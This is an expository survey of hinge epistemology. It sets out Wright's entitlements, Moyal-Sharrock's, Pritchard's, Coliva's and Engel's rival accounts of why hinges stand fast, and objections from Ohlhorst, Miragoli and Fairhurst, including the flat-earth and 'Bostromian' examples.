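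In *On Epistemic Alchemy*, Aidan McGlynn argues that alchemy can happen without closure. If I am entitled to trust that I am awake, I could apparently pinch myself, feel it, and so acquire evidence that I am awake, without inferring this from any other belief.

McGlynn also imagines that a friend tells me he ate cornflakes yesterday, and I conclude that the world didn't begin this morning. McGlynn thinks I could believe my friend without first having warrant for thinking there was a yesterday. This seems doubtful, because if I began to wonder whether the world was only a few hours old, I would have to distrust my friend's memory as much as my own.

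A stronger argument, which comes from John Hawthorne and which McGlynn uses in the later version, needs only very modest principles:

1. What I see is evidence that here is a hand.
2. So it is evidence that *either* here is a hand *or* there is a material world, since adding an alternative can't make a claim harder to support.
3. A hand is a material thing, so this either-or claim is true in exactly the same circumstances as "there is a material world".
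4. Evidence for a claim is also evidence for any claim that we know to be equivalent to it.
5. So what I see is evidence that there is a material world.

In 2014 Wright conceded that looking at the zebras gives a visitor evidence that they are not disguised mules, and that seeing a hand gives us evidence of a material world. But he denies that this evidence makes either conclusion more credible than it was when we merely trusted it. If the visitor starts out 0.95 confident that the animals are not disguised mules, looking at them might raise his confidence that they are zebras from 0.5 to nearly 0.95, but it can't raise his confidence in either claim above 0.95. Wright compares the visitor to someone who has just proved a theorem and then hears from a less able logician that he has proved it too. She has gained some evidence but no reason to be more confident.

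White's calculation supports this limit in the case of the mules, but it doesn't apply to the material world. There Wright has to assume that appearances can't support any belief more strongly than we already have reason to trust them. This assumption is plausible, but a dogmatist would deny it.

Evidence that can never make a conclusion more credible is of little use for checking that conclusion. A carpenter who measures the same board twice with the same tape learns nothing about whether the tape is accurate. Similarly, a person who wonders whether there is a material world learns nothing about the answer by looking at her hand.

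*Entitlement leaching and counter closure* traces both leaching and alchemy to closure, but points out that cornerstones matter to Wright mainly because they let us get from experience to ordinary beliefs. That makes leaching the more serious problem. Useless evidence for a material world does no harm to my belief that here is a hand, but if my trust in a material world wasn't good enough to begin with, I never had warrant for that belief.

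## Rival accounts of why hinges stand fast

Wright thinks that everyone has warrant for their hinges without having to earn it. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, Duncan Pritchard and Annalisa Coliva think that hinges have no warrant, but they disagree about why this is not a problem. Pascal Engel argues that we know many of our hinges.

### Moyal-Sharrock on acting with certainty

Moyal-Sharrock thinks that being certain of a hinge is a way of acting, closer to a reflex or a skill than to a belief. For example, people stepping out of the shower reach for a towel without forming any opinion about whether they have hands. Engel (2015), in *Epistemic norms and the limits of epistemology*, uses a similar example to explain Moyal-Sharrock's view.

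Moyal-Sharrock, in her half of the work she wrote with Pritchard, traces this idea to Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus* (1921), where he held that a sentence has sense only if it could be true and could also be false. The rules that make such sentences possible are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking they have no sense, though we can still put them into words. She thinks *On Certainty* applies the same idea to knowledge. She quotes Georg Henrik von Wright, who edited the notes with Anscombe and reasoned that if we have to accept a foundation before we can call anything known or true, the foundation itself can't be known or true.

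That last step is doubtful. A child has to trust her parents before she can learn what honesty is, but it is still either true or false that they are honest.

Moyal-Sharrock's list of hinges is the longest of the four and runs from "2 + 2 = 4" to "I have just had lunch". Engel writes in *Le savoir des charnières* that she thinks doubt about a hinge makes no sense. He objects that this view fits her universal hinges much better than the others. If I ate breakfast half asleep, I might well doubt later whether I had eaten it.

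The main objection to Moyal-Sharrock's account is that hinges behave like propositions. Coliva points out that we can deny them or use them in "if" sentences. "If here is a hand, there is a material world" seems true, and a reflex can't be the second half of an "if" sentence. Moyal-Sharrock can answer that this sentence contains only the hinge's doppelgänger, the factual claim that uses the same words. But a sceptic can then ask what right we have to accept the factual claim, and saying that the hinge needs no warrant doesn't answer this question.

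### Pritchard's overarching commitment

Pritchard agrees that nobody knows their hinges, but he thinks hinges are propositions. He calls our attitude to them a commitment rather than a belief in the ordinary sense, because it is visceral and does not respond to reasons. In a passage that Engel quotes, he compares two things he takes to be true: that Napoleon won at Austerlitz in 1805, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. He learned the first in some particular way, for instance from a teacher, but he never learned the second, because he was already presupposing it when he learned any history.

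Pritchard holds that everyone shares the über hinge, the commitment that one's beliefs are not radically mistaken, but the particular hinges that express it can vary from person to person.

Pritchard's *Epistemic Angst* (2016) uses this account against one of two sceptical arguments. The sceptic says that if I knew I had hands, I could deduce, and so know, that I am not a brain in a vat. Since I can't know that I am not a brain in a vat, I don't know that I have hands. This argument relies on closure, the principle that we can know what we deduce from things we know. Pritchard replies that closure applies only where someone could come to believe the conclusion by reasoning. Nobody acquires hinge commitments that way, so closure does not apply to them.

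Coliva objects that Pritchard has restricted closure to ordinary propositions rather than saved it. This seems right, because closure, unlike transmission, does not concern how anyone acquired their warrant.

The other sceptical argument is that my experience would be the same if I were hallucinating, so it can't favour the belief that there is a tree in front of me. Pritchard answers it with epistemological disjunctivism, which he takes from John McDowell. On this theory, when I really see a tree, my reason for believing it is there is that I see that it is there. Someone hallucinating a tree lacks that reason, even if she can't tell the difference. Coliva thinks Pritchard doesn't need this theory, because with the hinges in place, an ordinary experience already favours the belief that there is a tree, though the belief could still be false. She adds that disjunctivism conflicts with Wittgenstein,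 who at §12 reminds us of the expression "I thought I knew".

It is also doubtful that the overarching commitment never responds to reasons. Suppose a woman wakes up in a tank of fluid, and technicians show her the computer that has produced all her experiences since birth. She could reasonably conclude that she had been radically mistaken until that morning. Pritchard could reply that she has to trust what she sees now to reach this conclusion, so she is still committed to not being radically mistaken *now*. That is a good reply, but it makes the commitment so much narrower that it no longer covers most of what she believed the day before.

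### Coliva on what rationality includes

Coliva's list is the shortest. At least when discussing scepticism, she counts only very general assumptions as hinges, such as "There is an external world", "My sense organs are generally reliable" and "I am not the victim of sustained and lucid dreams". We need these to treat our experiences as evidence about the things around us.

Annalisa Coliva calls her view moderate because it falls between Pryor's liberal view of warrant and Wright's conservative one. She thinks that seeing a hand warrants my belief that there is a hand only if I *assume* that there is a material world, but that I don't need a warrant for this assumption and could not get one.

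On Coliva's account, therefore, Moore's proof fails for a slightly different reason than on Wright's. Wright said that Moore needed warrant for his conclusion before he could have warrant for his premise. Coliva says that nothing could give him warrant for the conclusion. On her view, I can have warrant for "here is a hand" but none for "there is a material world", so closure fails. She accepts this because closure fails only when the conclusion is a hinge, and in everyday life we rarely draw such conclusions.

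She then widens the notion of rationality. On her definition, it is rational to believe or assume a proposition in either of two cases:

- there is evidence that justifies it;
- nothing could justify it, but assuming it makes it possible to justify other things.

A sceptic counts only beliefs supported by evidence as rational. Coliva compares this to excluding the rules of chess from the game because they are not moves. If gathering evidence about objects is part of what we mean by being rational, the assumptions that make it possible are part of rationality too.

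Like Pritchard, Coliva objects that Wright's entitlements give us only practical reasons. But her account doesn't make hinges any more likely to be true either, since a rule can be essential to a practice that doesn't lead to the truth. She can answer that she never claimed to have warrant for hinges. She also says that anyone who still objects must be a sceptic about rationality itself. That may be so, but whether our way of gathering evidence leads to the truth is still an intelligible question, and her definition of rationality doesn't answer it.

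### Engel on hinges as knowledge

In his 2015 paper, Engel starts from norms such as "believe only what is true" and "believe only what you have enough evidence for". He asks how hinges could guide belief alongside these norms if they are rules, as Moyal-Sharrock and many other readers of Wittgenstein think. A geologist dating a fossil presupposes that the earth is very old, but this gives her no method for dating it. A mathematician may be certain that she has a body, but that has no bearing on her proof. Engel concludes that hinges either have nothing to do with the theory of knowledge or are things we know in the ordinary way, and he defends the second option.

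He thinks that many local and personal hinges are presuppositions of a particular context, which people notice only when something goes wrong. His example in the French paper is a scene from the Laurel and Hardy film *Block-Heads* (1938). Hardy finds Laurel in a wheelchair at a military hospital and assumes he has lost a leg. When Laurel gets up and walks, Hardy complains that Laurel never told him he had two legs, and Laurel answers that Hardy never asked. We know many things in this unspoken way, such as that elephants don't wear pyjamas, even though we have probably never considered the question.

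For universal hinges, Engel appeals to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge. Infants have systems for keeping track of objects, places and numbers. These systems work automatically, last for life and resemble those of many other animals. Engel argues that they are reliable, and that reliability is enough for knowledge even if nobody can give reasons. He thinks this is how we know that there are physical objects and that things don't disappear when we stop looking at them. He says Martians would probably have different hinges.

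Engel's account of contextual presuppositions is less secure. Some philosophers think the standard for knowing something changes with the conversation, so a presupposition can count as known in one setting and not in another. Engel rejects that theory and admits that, without it, taking these presuppositions for granted is not enough to make them knowledge. But he can still say that we know many personal hinges through memory, which is generally reliable.

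The more serious problem is that Engel's account leaves out the hinges that most interest a sceptic. In 2015 he conceded to Pritchard that it is hard to see how anyone could know through a reliable process that the world is more than five minutes old. In the French paper he says that core knowledge doesn't include "I am not deceived by an evil demon" either. He admits that his account begs the question against the sceptic, and he does not offer it as a refutation.

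Even knowledge that there are physical objects is harder to attribute to an infant than it seems. An infant who reaches behind a screen for a toy shows that she expects the toy to be there. But she would do the same if idealism were true, so this expectation falls far short of knowing that idealism is false.

### Four ways of being unable to give something up

Hinge epistemologists often say that we can't give up our hinges, but they mean different things by it. The examples in this table are not hinges, which makes the differences easier to see.

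| Sense of "cannot" | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | She would stay certain whatever she learned | A nervous flyer expects every plane to crash |
| Intelligible | Nobody could make sense of her if she denied it | Someone says that a triangle has four sides |
| Rational | Without it, she would have no reasons left to judge by | A historian of Rome distrusts every text and ruin |
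| Practical | Without it, she could not do something she needs to do | A climber has only one rope to get down by |

Pritchard's talk of visceral commitments suggests the psychological sense, while Moyal-Sharrock is mostly concerned with the intelligible one. Coliva argues that Wittgenstein never meant the psychological sense, because he took a hinge's certainty to come from its role in our practices, not from how sure anyone feels. She uses the rational sense herself and thinks Wright relies on the practical one, though he would say that the need in question is for truth. Engel doesn't have to say that we can't give up our hinges, since people can forget or stop believing things they know.

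A certainty can be impossible to give up in one sense but not in another. Most people couldn't stop being certain that they are alive, even if they tried. JK, the patient who said she was dead, had lost that certainty, yet her interviewer could follow what she said. The climber can doubt that her rope will hold even though she can't do without it.

A belief can be false even if we are psychologically, rationally or practically unable to give it up. The nervous flyer is usually wrong, the Roman sources might all be forgeries, and the rope might break. The exception seems to be a belief whose denial makes no sense, because then there is nothing for us to be wrong about. This exception covers claims like the one about triangles, but not the belief that the world is more than five minutes old, because we can understand the suggestion that it began five minutes ago perfectly well.

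### Ophelia and the flat earth

People can also be unable to give up a prejudice. Jakob Ohlhorst (2022), in *Is There a Problem of Demarcation for Hinges?*, imagines a woman named Ophelia who is certain that the earth is flat. She says that most photographs of a round earth come from NASA, which she thinks also faked the moon landings. She adds that people would fall off a round earth, which assumes that gravity doesn't pull them towards its centre.

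Ophelia doesn't change her mind when shown contrary evidence, but you might not either. Ohlhorst asks what you would think if a billionaire friend flew you 30 kilometres up and the earth looked like a flat disc. You would probably suspect your friend of playing a trick.

Ohlhorst argues that hinge epistemologists face a version of the demarcation problem in philosophy of science, which is how to tell science from pseudoscience. We value hinges because they make knowledge possible, so if some lead people to knowledge and others to false beliefs, the first are better. This counts against trying to avoid the problem by saying that hinges come before all assessment, so that no hinge is better than another.

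We could instead judge hinges by whether they work in practice. Ohlhorst objects that this test is too easy to pass. Someone who knocks on a ladder in a special rhythm to stop it from melting will find that the ritual seems to work, because the ladder never melts. Contradictory certainties can also pass the test. Someone certain that the earth is flat could earn a good living by blogging about it, while a sailor who wants to get quickly from Tokyo to Manzanillo, Mexico, had better assume that the earth is round.

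Moyal-Sharrock could call Ophelia's certainty pathological, since she quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we would regard Moore as demented if he denied his truisms. Ohlhorst asks what makes a certainty pathological. If it is disagreement with one's community, many great discoveries were pathological at first. His example is Georges Lemaître, a priest and physicist whom some colleagues suspected of religious bias when he suggested that the universe began with a Big Bang. If it is an inability to cope with life, some delusions don't count, because a man convinced he has a radio in his head may cope very well. Ohlhorst concludes that delusions are pathological because they cut people off from how things are. Moyal-Sharrock can't easily agree, because she thinks hinges are neither true nor false.

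Moyal-Sharrock could look at what Ophelia does. If Ophelia books a flight from Sydney to Santiago that takes about twelve hours, far too little time to cover the distance shown on the usual flat-earth map, perhaps she doesn't live by her flat-earth theory. But people do live by many prejudices. An employer to whom it never occurs to interview a woman for a senior job may act on his certainty without thinking about it, and be surprised when asked to defend it. His certainty fits Moyal-Sharrock's description better than Ophelia's does.

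The über hinge doesn't exclude Ophelia either. She thinks nearly everyone else is radically mistaken, and she can say that her certainty about the earth expresses her confidence that she isn't. Pritchard also lets people's particular commitments differ greatly. In *Quasi-Fideism and Epistemic Relativism*, he treats a believer's most basic religious commitments as arational, and thinks this doesn't set religious belief apart from other belief. He may be right about religion, but he needs some further way to exclude the employer.

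Coliva does better here because her list is so short. We can collect evidence without assuming that the earth is flat or that women make bad managers, so neither assumption is part of rationality, and both are open to ordinary investigation. But she has difficulty with rival assumptions as general as her own. Martin Miragoli (2025), in *Hinge Epistemology?*, imagines a community of "Bostromians", named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who take it for granted that they live in a computer simulation. When they look at a chair, they come to believe that there is a *virtual* chair in front of them, and give the same reasons we would give for our belief. Miragoli argues that Coliva can't explain why their beliefs would be any less justified than ours.

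Miragoli also imagines people who settle everyday questions by consulting the positions of the planets. Coliva can reply, as she did about Bellarmine and his Bible, that they must use their eyes to see the planets, so astrology is not a basic method. He answers that we need ears or eyes to learn from other people, yet testimony may still be a basic source of knowledge. But Coliva also requires that other ways of finding things out depend on a basic method, and hardly anything depends on astrology, which weakens his answer.

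The Bostromians are a better example, though they differ from us less than Miragoli suggests. They trust their senses to tell them that the chair will stay where it is and hold their weight. They seem to share Coliva's assumption that the senses are generally reliable, and to disagree with us only about what chairs ultimately are. If they gave up that assumption too, they could collect no evidence about chairs, virtual or otherwise. So Coliva can exclude ordinary prejudices, but she can't show that we are right about the ultimate nature of things and the Bostromians are wrong.

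Engel's answer is the simplest. Nobody can know something false, so Ophelia doesn't know that the earth is flat, however certain she is. The same is true of the employer, and would be even if a whole profession agreed with him. But Ophelia can accept Engel's definition and say that she is the one who knows. The definition distinguishes knowledge from mere certainty, but we can't use it to find out which we have. This hardly matters for the earth's shape, because Ophelia could sail with Penelope and compare the distances. It matters more for hinges that nobody can investigate independently.

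In *Trust Responsibly*, Ohlhorst proposes judging hinges partly by the intellectual character of the people who hold them. He argues that entitlement to a hinge requires epistemic virtue, so that a person's trust isn't arbitrary. This explains what seems wrong with Ophelia even before we look at the earth, since she dismisses all new evidence as part of the conspiracy. Ohlhorst also holds that people can't exercise these virtues without trusting some hinges. Someone raised on a bad hinge could therefore reason very carefully and still never discover what is wrong with it.

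### Miragoli's challenge to Coliva and Pritchard

Miragoli's main conclusion is that neither Coliva nor Pritchard has a satisfactory answer to radical scepticism. He discusses them together under the name "framework reading", since both think that we assess beliefs within a framework of hinges that we can't assess in the same way. He allows that this could block the sceptical argument from closure. He is more worried by an older kind of scepticism, named after the Greek philosopher Pyrrho. If we keep asking for reasons, the reasons will go on for ever, go round in a circle or stop at something that has no support. Coliva and Pritchard stop at hinges. Slightly simplified, his challenge is:

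1. All our beliefs ultimately rest on hinges.
2. A belief is rational only if it rests on support that is not arbitrary, circular or endless.
3. Nothing supports the hinges.
4. So none of our beliefs is rational.

Coliva rejects the second claim by widening the notion of rationality. Miragoli thinks Coliva thereby avoids scepticism only by accepting an extreme relativism, on which systems like the Bostromians' are as rational as ours.

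Pritchard accepts the first three claims but denies that the fourth follows. He thinks our beliefs as a whole may lack support even though each has good support of its own. His example is his knowledge that his car is dark blue, which he thinks is compatible with his being radically mistaken in general. Miragoli replies that a brain in a vat could have exactly the same experience, so we need to know why the experience supports a belief about a car and not just one about how things look.

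Pritchard's disjunctivist answer is that he sees the car and the brain in a vat doesn't. Miragoli asks whether Pritchard must also recognise that seeing the car is a good reason for his belief. If he must, the sceptic can ask what supports that recognition, and the regress starts again. If he need not, from his own point of view it might as well be an accident that his belief is justified.

This is a difficulty for Pritchard, who wants people to have reasons that they can recognise by reflection. Engel would accept the second option with little reluctance, since he thinks that reliability is enough for knowledge. Against Coliva, the argument shows only that she can't say that people with other hinges are less rational than we are. She can still say that it is rational to believe that the car is blue.

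### Different theories for different hinges

Jordi Fairhurst (2025), in *Hinge Epistemology: Why Choose?*, thinks the debate has reached a stalemate because the competing theorists all assume that hinges have the same basic features and that one theory must therefore explain them all. He proposes restricting each theory to the hinges it explains well, so that the theories complement each other.

Wittgenstein's examples are so varied that it would be surprising if they all stood fast for the same reason. Moyal-Sharrock's account suits the certainty of a one-year-old reaching for a toy. "My senses are generally reliable" looks like one of Coliva's conditions for gathering evidence. And my memory of where I have been seems to give me knowledge that I have never been to Bulgaria.

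But Fairhurst's proposal could make it easier to defend a prejudice. If several theories are correct, the employer can look for the one that best suits his certainty about women, whereas if only one were correct, he would have to show that his certainty fits it. He might say that his certainty shows in how he acts and so needs no evidence, as with the one-year-old and her toy. We would have to answer that his certainty is different, because anyone can check it by looking at how well women do the job.
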